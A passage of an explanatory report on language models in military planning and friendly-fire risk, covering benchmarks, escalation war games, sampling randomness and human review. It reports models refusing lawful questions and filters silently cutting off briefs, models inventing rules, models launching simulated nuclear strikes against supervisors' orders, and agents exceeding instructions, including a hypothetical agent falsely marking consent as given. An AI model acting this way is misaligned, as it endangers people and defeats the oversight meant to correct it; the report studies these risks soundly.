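Later experiments have been more complex but have produced few figures on the quality of the plans. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools from different companies. The first identified what was happening, the second matched weapons to it and the third wrote courses of action. One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no accuracy figure. If each of three linked tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 91% of the time.

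In the next sprint, the rules of engagement changed during the simulation, which is a useful test of whether software adapts to new limits. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again describes faster decisions without reporting how many were right.

### Language models and the first step of planning

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on current language models. It tested them on mission analysis, in which staff define the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. The staff list the tasks, the limits on what the force may do, the facts, the assumptions and the information the commander still needs.

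Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents. Some reports were unconfirmed and some figures conflicted, as in a real headquarters. Each AI model had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model then graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by experts.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Averaged over the 16 models in the main comparison, success depended on where the answer was:

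| Where the answer was | Share of required points that models included |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

About 60% of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements, though the researchers could not classify 28%. A reviewer has no wrong sentence to notice when something is omitted, as with the missing call to headquarters in the A Company example. Models did best on the limits a commander must respect, the closest thing in the test to coordination measures, but still missed 28% of those points. They found only 31% of the points about what the commander still needed to know, a category that would include questions such as "Where is A Company now?"

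The briefs also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, about two of them critical. One such mistake is treating a moderate-confidence assessment as confirmed fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes, at 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth for the number of required points it included. A headquarters might therefore have to choose between a model that leaves out less and one that makes fewer harmful mistakes.

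Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combine the two in a weighted score:

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of listed mistakes made) ÷ weight of all requirements

Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and each mistake subtracts 5 or 9. Suppose the requirements in a scenario add up to 300 points. A brief that earns 190 but contains two 9-point and two 5-point mistakes scores (190 − 28) ÷ 300 = 0.54. Muse Spark's average was 0.574. Meeting one more critical requirement therefore offsets a critical mistake. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a commander can't make up for shelling a friendly company by getting the rest of the plan right.

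The test did not score people, so it cannot show whether models do worse than a human staff. Four experienced planners who graded a sample of the items agreed with one another only moderately, so a good human brief would probably not get full marks either. The word limit may explain some of the omissions, although models had the same weak points in briefs that stayed under the limit. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge. The company has little reason to make AI look bad at planning, but low scores for a language model on its own could help it sell a larger system built around one.

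### Military rules, and models that refuse to answer

Another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models know the rules for using force. It has 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. One question asks when an attack expected to kill 15 civilians may go ahead. Another concerns an official's duty to answer a query about a general's financial disclosure, so a high score does not measure only judgement in battle.

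The researchers say they tested 21 models, but they list scores for only 20. Accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Most of the models were small or already old, and even the newer ones, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are well behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were used in the mission analysis test. Today's best models would probably score close to 100%, which would make ARMOR of little use for comparing them.

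Johns and colleagues report that some models invent rules when asked to justify an action. They do not report how often this happens, and a multiple-choice score cannot show it, because a model can pick the right answer for a made-up reason. An invented rule could cause friendly fire if it led an officer to believe that a strike needed no further coordination, or leave troops without support if it wrongly forbade a strike.

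Other models sometimes refuse lawful requests. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions (1.7%). Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some models' safety filters, including on questions about weapons control status, the orders that tell air defence crews when they may fire. Refusals were rare but tended to involve questions about the use of force, when a crew may have little time to find the answer elsewhere.

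Better models have not solved this problem. In the mission analysis test, a content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs for one crisis and four of five for another. The text stopped mid-sentence, with no message that the model had refused. An officer would notice an outright refusal and ask someone else, but could mistake a cut-off brief for a technical fault and use the part that arrived.

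### Maps, field hardware and very small tests

A planner must also read a map correctly. *FRIEDA*, a 2025 benchmark for models that can interpret images, sorted the models' mistakes by type. Nearly 10% were errors with the map's scale, about 9% came from choosing the wrong place or feature from its labels, and another 3% came from overlooking that north was not at the top. Hallucinations made up only 1.2%. A model that confuses a scale or label could move a target onto a friendly position without inventing anything. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but the list of mistakes is a useful guide to what a military test should include.

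Troops at the front may have to run a model on a small computer, which often requires storing the model's internal numbers less precisely. Li and colleagues tested models on scenarios from past wars and found that this compression severely reduced performance. A good score for a model in a data centre may therefore not apply to the compressed version that a battalion carries. Li and colleagues also found that models planned worse in difficult terrain and when one side greatly outnumbered the other.

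Some military evaluations are too small to support much of a conclusion. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three small models' answers to five tactical questions. The models' average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. With 15 ratings per model, the best and worst were only six points apart in total, and one pilot scoring slightly differently could account for that gap. The ratings also reflect how good the answers seemed to the pilots, and a fluent answer can seem good even if it leaves out a friendly unit.

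### Why an average score says little about rare, lethal errors

Suppose two tools each make 97 good plans out of 100. The first tool's three bad plans give an aircraft too little fuel, which the crew will notice before take-off, while the second tool's send artillery fire onto friendly troops. No army should treat the two tools as equally safe, though both score 97%. A tool that scores 90% could be safer than the second one if all its errors are as easy to spot as a shortage of fuel.

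Testers therefore need to count the dangerous errors separately. If they find none, that is good news, but how good depends on how many times they looked. Let *p* be the chance that a plan contains a dangerous error. The chance of seeing no such error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is:

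*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials this gives 0.00994, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials with no dangerous error | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence | Dangerous plans per 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 519 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 39,000 | 0.008% | 0.08 |

A commander who relies on 300 clean trials accepts that the true rate might be 1%, though it could be far lower or even zero. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If each had come from a separate plan, a 1% rate would have meant about ten dangerous plans that day, and reviewers would have had to catch all of them. Roughly 13,000 targets were struck in the first 38 days. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one dangerous plan in 13,000, testers would need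 about 39,000 trials without a failure.

The same standard should apply to people. Staff in DASH-3 produced unworkable plans about half the time, and nobody has published how many of those would have endangered friendly troops. A tool could make dangerous errors at a worrying rate and still be safer than the staff it assists.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and in planning tests they often are not. One company's 6,000 solutions in DASH-2 answered only about 20 problems. If a tool ignores cloud cover, it may fail on every cloudy problem and on none of the clear ones, so 300 plans for the same clear afternoon provide little more evidence than one.

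## Why is a model's behaviour hard to predict, and what do war games show?

A language model with a clean test record may still behave differently in the field. It selects its words partly at random, and small changes in wording or context can change its answer. Its supplier may also change the model, and war produces situations unlike anything in its training data.

Researchers have put language models through simulated crises, or war games, to see what they recommend. Models differ widely in how readily they escalate or choose civilian targets, and the same model often gives different advice on the same question. None of the games measured friendly fire, so any conclusions about it are inferences.

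### Random sampling

The random draw that picks each piece of text starts from scores that the model gives the candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If candidate *i* has the score *s*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ (the sum of e^(*s*/*T*) over all candidates)

Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent samples one of two whole actions. It can advise the officer to hold fire and call A Company, or to fire on the farm, and holding fire scores 2 points more. At temperature 1, the odds in favour of holding fire are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent advises holding fire 88% of the time and firing 12%. If the same choice comes up in ten turns, the chance that the agent advises firing at least once is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%.

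| Temperature | More likely action | Less likely action | Less likely action at least once in ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.2 | more than 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Although randomness in a model's answers helps planners who want ten different courses of action, it is a problem when an officer wants to know whether a target is safe to hit.

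The largest test of how often models contradict themselves is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five times each at temperature 1, for about 380,000 answers in all. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model's five answers all matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

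The answers were more consistent than these figures suggest. A model that gave its most common answer 88% of the time would still give the same answer in all five runs only 53% of the time, so 43% is far from random guessing. The researchers also shuffled the answer options before every run, which may account for some of the disagreement. But an officer normally asks only once, and cannot know whether the answer is the model's usual one.

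Some models were much more consistent than others. Gemini's five answers to each escalation question agreed 72% of the time, compared with 25% for DeepSeek's. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

### What temperature 0 does not fix

At temperature 0, the software always takes the candidate with the highest score instead of drawing at random. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that a small model, Mistral 7B, escalated 48% less in a war game when they lowered the temperature from 1 to almost 0. The results also varied less from one game to the next.

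But a change in wording changes the scores themselves, while temperature affects only how the model draws from them. Suppose the officer rephrases the request, and holding fire goes from 2 points ahead of firing to 1 point behind. At temperature 1, the chance that the agent advises firing rises from 12% to 73%. At temperature 0, it rises from 0% to 100%. If the testers used only the first wording, the agent would advise holding fire in all 300 trials at temperature 0, and the testers would not learn that it advises firing under the second.

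*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) measures this effect in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the study is still useful because they answered in their own words, as they would for a staff officer. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same briefing, scored the difference between every pair, and repeated this 20 times per model. A score of 0 means the texts are identical, and a score near 1 means they are unrelated. Swapping words for synonyms typically produced a score of 0.08, while changing the meaning produced 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance, and all five models scored above that at temperature 1.

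They then set the temperature to 0 and wrote 20 versions of the briefing that differed only in phrasing. For three of the four models in this part of the study, the answers varied about as much as they had for a single wording at temperature 0.2. That is much less than at temperature 1, but still more than rephrasing should cause. In the table above, a temperature of 0.2 almost eliminates the less likely action, but a long answer involves many choices, some between options that are much less than 2 points apart.

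A high inconsistency score does not necessarily mean that two answers differ dangerously, because the score does not distinguish a change of emphasis from a change in action, such as moving a ship. In one high-scoring pair of GPT-4 answers (0.73), both began with diplomacy at the United Nations. One then advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel, while the other proposed $200 million for automated defences and let crews use flares and sound cannons. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that answers were more consistent when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because there were fewer reasonable recommendations to make.

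Context affects a model's answers as much as phrasing does. Jensen and colleagues gave the models identical scenarios with different countries in the leading role. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sound strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The effect of option order is harder to defend. On arms control questions with two options, Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever option came second 65% of the time. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Allied headquarters that question the same model in different languages might therefore get different advice.

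Even at temperature 0, a model may give different answers to the same question. Shrivastava and colleagues left Claude out of their temperature 0 tests because Anthropic warned that the model's answers could still vary.

### New versions and unfamiliar situations

When a supplier updates a model, the model's scores change. The new version may be better on average but worse at a particular task. For example, the old version might always have written the time beside a unit's position, while the new one writes shorter summaries and leaves it out. A headquarters that rents access to the model may not notice until someone needs the time and finds it missing.

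Published war games show how far two models from one supplier can differ, although they do not compare a model before and after a routine update. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) includes a game with no initial conflict. In it, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had an average escalation score of 20.9 and took 1.2 nuclear actions per game, while GPT-4 scored 9.8 and took none. Nobody could have predicted the size of this improvement from tests of GPT-3.5. Jensen and colleagues accordingly limit their findings to the exact versions they tested.

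Situations unlike the training data are the hardest source of unpredictability to measure, because testers can't write a scenario for something they haven't thought of. Nuclear crises are an extreme case, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers. A model can learn about nuclear war between great powers only from theory, fiction and the records of crises that ended peacefully. Rivera and colleagues suspect that models escalate partly because scholars have written more about how wars escalate than about how to de-escalate them, but they did not test this.

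Ordinary actions by friendly troops can also create situations unfamiliar to the model. An ally may arrive with a vehicle that appears in few photographs, or a battalion may drive captured enemy trucks. The model will still produce a fluent answer. None of the war-game studies varied how familiar a situation was, so they cannot show how much less reliable that answer would be.

### Early games: escalation, and a comparison with experts

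Rivera and colleagues had a language model play eight fictional countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in all. They scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

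All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score sometimes rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that could predict these jumps. Nuclear attacks made up only about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, but a game contained more than 500 actions, so this came to more than one nuclear attack per game. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions. An army would not have bought this version, but its results show how much of a model's restraint comes from that training.

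The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game, which most studies do not do. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had them advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to human behaviour.

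In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but some were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order. When the briefing included them, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire. The instruction to protect American lives may have outweighed the instruction to avoid escalation. A staff officer who adds a sensible instruction to a prompt could likewise change a model's behaviour in ways they did not expect.

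The simulated discussions were also a poor imitation of real staff discussions. The players hardly disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A commander who asks one model to play several advisers is therefore unlikely to get several independent opinions.

### Civilian targets and deadlines

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to study targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games of a 14-turn air war among six countries. Half of the 30 possible actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets, such as a hospital, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a railway station, that serve both soldiers and civilians.

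| Model | Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per game | Dual-use targets struck per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Attacking a purely civilian target breaks the law of war, but attacking a dual-use target may be lawful if the military gain justifies the harm. The models mostly avoided civilian targets. Six countries each taking three actions a turn make 252 choices in a game, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets, whereas Gemini averaged 0.9. Even so, Gemini had about a one in six chance of striking a civilian target at least once in a game.

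The strikes also became more harmful as the games went on. Drinkall used past wars to estimate the deaths from striking each civilian and dual-use target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, but the trend is a reason to make tests last as long as the operation the model is meant to support.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

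For anyone testing a model, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four that it played against other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it won six out of eight. Its peak escalation in a typical game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Its opponents had to forecast its moves, and in two games Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would also have expected restraint.

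This is still a small sample. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different stories, which may explain some of the change. The jump in escalation is harder to attribute to chance than the pattern of wins.

Three actions by players resulted in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose this deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a game rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had still escalated far enough for an accident to have that result.

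### How far to trust the games

No one dies in a war game, and players must choose from a fixed list of actions. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. In Drinkall's game, offering so many strikes may have encouraged violence. The format can also greatly change the results. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament, but every model in Jensen and colleagues' test, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Payne's games were long contests against an opponent, with a winner and a loser, while Jensen's test was a series of single questions. Neither figure estimates how often GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

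The differences between runs are better evidence than the level of violence. They do not depend on whether the model treats the scenario as real, because the scenario is the same each time.

Critics also point out that prompts shape the results. Elbaum and Panter cut escalation by 57% by adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about ways to de-escalate, and the nuclear attacks stopped. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8%, although it sounds just as helpful. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment used one small model, with ten games per setting, but the effect of the de-escalation prompt was large. A similarly short addition could probably make a model more aggressive, and many people in a headquarters write prompts.

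People also escalate in war games, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that no military staff meets. Rivera and colleagues report that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but only Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to people and to models, and the models they tested are now obsolete. The studies by Drinkall, by Payne, and by Jensen and colleagues had no human players. Nobody has checked whether five officers asked the same nuclear question separately would agree more than 43% of the time, and they might well not.

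Finally, the models differ too much to support the general claim that language models escalate. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Caution in one test is also a poor guide to caution in another, so an army may not solve the problem by buying a model that tested as cautious. A Gemini model struck the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's games, but a later Gemini model was the only one to choose all-out nuclear war in Payne's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using a nuclear weapon, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

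Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024), in *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, argue that the debate focuses too much on the models and too little on the institutions around them. In their view, a model reflects its training data and the question it receives, so developers who want restraint can train and instruct it accordingly. They think it matters just as much whether the organisation gives the model a narrow task, tests it for that task and teaches officers how it fails. In a war game they cite, knowing less about a rival's AI did not significantly change how experts rated the risk of escalation. The players adapted, for example by sending clearer signals of peaceful intent.

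Elbaum and Panter's result supports this view, as does the fact that models answer narrow questions more consistently. But an institution can only manage behaviour that it knows about. Two years later, the same three researchers and others found that models often change their answers between identical runs, and concluded that such answers are not a sound basis for high-stakes decisions. Good instructions reduce this variation but do not remove it, and they may need rewriting whenever the supplier changes the model.

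### What this means for friendly fire

A model that tends to escalate does not necessarily tend to fire on its own side. The games mostly posed questions on which reasonable people disagree, whereas everyone in a headquarters wants to avoid hitting friendly troops. Models are usually consistent when one answer is clearly better. When asked whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons, they almost always said no, and all five runs agreed for 99% of the questions. This consistency also follows from the sampling formula. If the scores of two actions differ by 10 points instead of 2, the model chooses the worse one about once in 22,000 draws at temperature 1.

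If an agent's data clearly place A Company at the farm, it will therefore probably advise against firing almost every time. Its advice is unpredictable when the situation is ambiguous, for example when the position report is 40 minutes old, there is an order to advance, and nobody can see the uniforms of the people at the farm. The agent might then warn the officer in one run and not in the next. If it gives the warning 88% of the time, there is a 72% chance that at least one officer in ten such requests gets no warning. Investigators who put the same question to the agent after an accident might receive the warning and wrongly conclude that the officer had ignored it.

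Payne's results with deadlines also show that tests with unhurried prompts may miss a change in behaviour. That is a danger for requests for fire, which are often urgent. A prompt may mention, for example, that the target will be gone in four minutes. However, Payne's deadlines involved losing a simulated war, which is a very different kind of pressure, so his results do not show that urgency would make an agent skip a check on friendly positions.

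A model's aggressiveness affects the risk of friendly fire indirectly, through the number of strikes it proposes. If one model proposes twice as many strikes as another and each strike carries the same risk to friendly troops, it will cause twice as many accidents. Reviewers will also have less time for each proposal.

Agents add the risk that the software does more than anyone asked. In 2026 OpenAI published cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions, sometimes by treating a routine request as permission for something else. These were civilian systems, and the cases do not show how often this happens. In a headquarters, the equivalent might be an agent that has to get a neighbouring unit's consent before it submits a request for artillery fire. If the unit does not answer, the agent should stop and tell the officer, but it might instead mark the consent as given to finish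 the task. Unlike an agent that misreads an order, this one would have the right instruction and target area but would still remove the check that protects the neighbouring unit.

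## Can the people in charge catch the model's mistakes?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders prepared to stop and board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation, but military aircraft were already in the air.

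People can therefore catch a language model's mistakes, at least when someone checks the evidence behind the answer. Reviewers are much less likely to catch them if they see only the model's output or rely on the same faulty record as the software.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four unnamed sources told them that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it and two said aircraft were airborne. The details of how close the operation came to starting therefore rest on fewer sources than the claim that there was an operation.

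Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* traces the mistake to an analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for US special forces. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and drew the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

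The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Officers have good reason to trust the standard format, because producing it used to take a trained analyst some work. A language model can produce it in seconds from an unchecked claim. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer as it stood, someone would probably have asked where it came from.

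Several important facts are still unknown:

- **The chatbot.** It could have been a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the tool was GenAI.mil. That platform is for unclassified work, so a different tool seems more likely, unless the analyst broke the rules.
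- **The cargo.** CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.
- **The earlier checks.** TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that there is no information on how anyone verified the report before it spread, or on whether the analyst knew about the error.
- **The reason for the second look.** None of these accounts explains why officials re-examined the intelligence when they did. Most do not say who these officials were, though The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts.

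Comparing the report with the intelligence it was based on revealed the error. Anyone with access to that intelligence could have made the same comparison before the report went out, but the analyst, the people who received the report and those who planned the boarding all missed the error.

The circumstances also made it easier to catch the mistake late. A cargo ship moves slowly, and boarding a Chinese one could start a conflict with a nuclear power, so senior people had time and a strong reason to ask questions. An artillery strike on a farm a few kilometres from the front gets much less attention, and the officer who approves it may have only minutes.

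One source told CNN that the intelligence agencies had seen similar hallucinations before. Nobody has published how many there were or how many were caught by people. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. Even if only one in a million of those prompts led to a false report, there would be tens of false reports.

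Officials also told CNN that the US government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before someone acts on it. According to Israel National News, the source who saw little guidance on preventing friendly fire was referring in particular to how "having a human in the loop" would prevent it. This is one anonymous person's view, but the gap is real, because a rule that a person must approve each strike does not specify what that person has to check.

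### Why people accept a machine's answer, or ignore it

Automation bias, the over-reliance on a machine's output seen in the Patriot crews, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike because an agent has labelled A Company's vehicles as an enemy platoon. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the agent's answer leaves out A Company and the officer does not ask about friendly troops.

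In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simple simulator with gauges that the researchers described as completely reliable. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was usually right. When the computer failed to report a problem, these students missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students without the computer. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. The students were not trained pilots, and no lives were at risk. But they had the correct information in front of them throughout, so an officer with an accurate map on screen may still not use it.

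In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to friendly fire. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Participants could change their first answer after seeing a recommendation described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system.

The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, though this levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could make some officers trust AI more than they should. This is an inference, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public, and officers who identify aircraft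 for a living might behave differently.

Some of the best experiments on experts who use language models come from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with a known answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest. They probably caught many of the errors, since copying all of them should have lowered the score much further, but their medical knowledge and AI training did not fully protect them.

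Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite problem in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave GPT-4 to half of 50 US doctors and let the other half use only their usual reference works. The median diagnostic scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model could have got better answers from it than they gave. Some may have distrusted it, and others may not have known how to prompt it as carefully as the researchers did when they tested it alone.

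The two studies suggest that experts have trouble telling when a model is right. Telling them to trust it less would lead them to accept fewer of its wrong answers but reject more of its right ones. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people also tend to lose confidence in a program after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are.

Too little trust in an AI agent can also cause friendly fire. Suppose the agent warns an officer ten times that friendly troops may be near a target, and each time a radio call shows that the area is clear. The eleventh time, the officer may skip the call. After ten false alarms it is reasonable to guess that the area is clear again, but if that guess is wrong, the officer could order a strike on friendly troops.

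According to Ynetnews, several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may be more inclined to trust them without enough scrutiny. Nobody measured this, but it fits with the finding that people with a little knowledge rely on AI most. The officials also said the technology increases the pressure to produce intelligence quickly. That would leave analysts of any age less time to check the tools' output.

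### The arithmetic of review

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and one person has to review them all, that person would have 86 seconds for each, even without pausing or sleeping. That is enough time to read a proposal and look at the map, but probably not to open the original position reports, notice that the latest one is 40 minutes old, call the company by radio and wait for an answer.

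Suppose, again for illustration, that 2% of the recommendations are wrong, which is 20 a day. A reviewer who catches 80% of them misses four, and one who catches half misses ten. The table also includes more accurate models and a less attentive reviewer.

| Wrong recommendations per day | Left if the reviewer catches 80% | Left if the reviewer catches 50% | Left if the reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
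| 20 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A better model does not necessarily make the model and its human reviewer safer as a team. If a model that gives 1,000 recommendations a day makes five mistakes instead of 20, the reviewer sees 199 good recommendations for every bad one and may stop looking carefully. If the share of mistakes caught then falls from 80% to 20%, four a day still get through, the same number as before. In practice attention might fall less than this, in which case the better model would help. An army can find out only by measuring how many mistakes its reviewers catch as well as how many the model makes.

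Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If the reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 errors also rejects 5% of the 980 sound recommendations, 49 of the 65 rejections, or about three-quarters, would be mistaken. Some of those mistakes might leave troops under attack without artillery support, so commanders would have a reason to press the reviewer to approve more recommendations.

An army can give each decision more time by adding reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours without a break. Palantir's Shyam Sankar says that 50 people once planned 1,000 strikes in two weeks, which comes to 4,000 hours of work at 40 hours a week each. By his account of Maven, planning the same number with the software would take about 171 hours, even with ten minutes of review per strike. If his figures are right, careful review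 would take less than a twentieth of the labour that the software saves. But an army might not have enough trained reviewers, and some targets disappear in less than ten minutes.

A headquarters could also spend more time checking strikes close to its own troops and less on the others. But this works only if it knows where its troops are, and in the A Company example the recorded position was wrong.

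### The school in Minab

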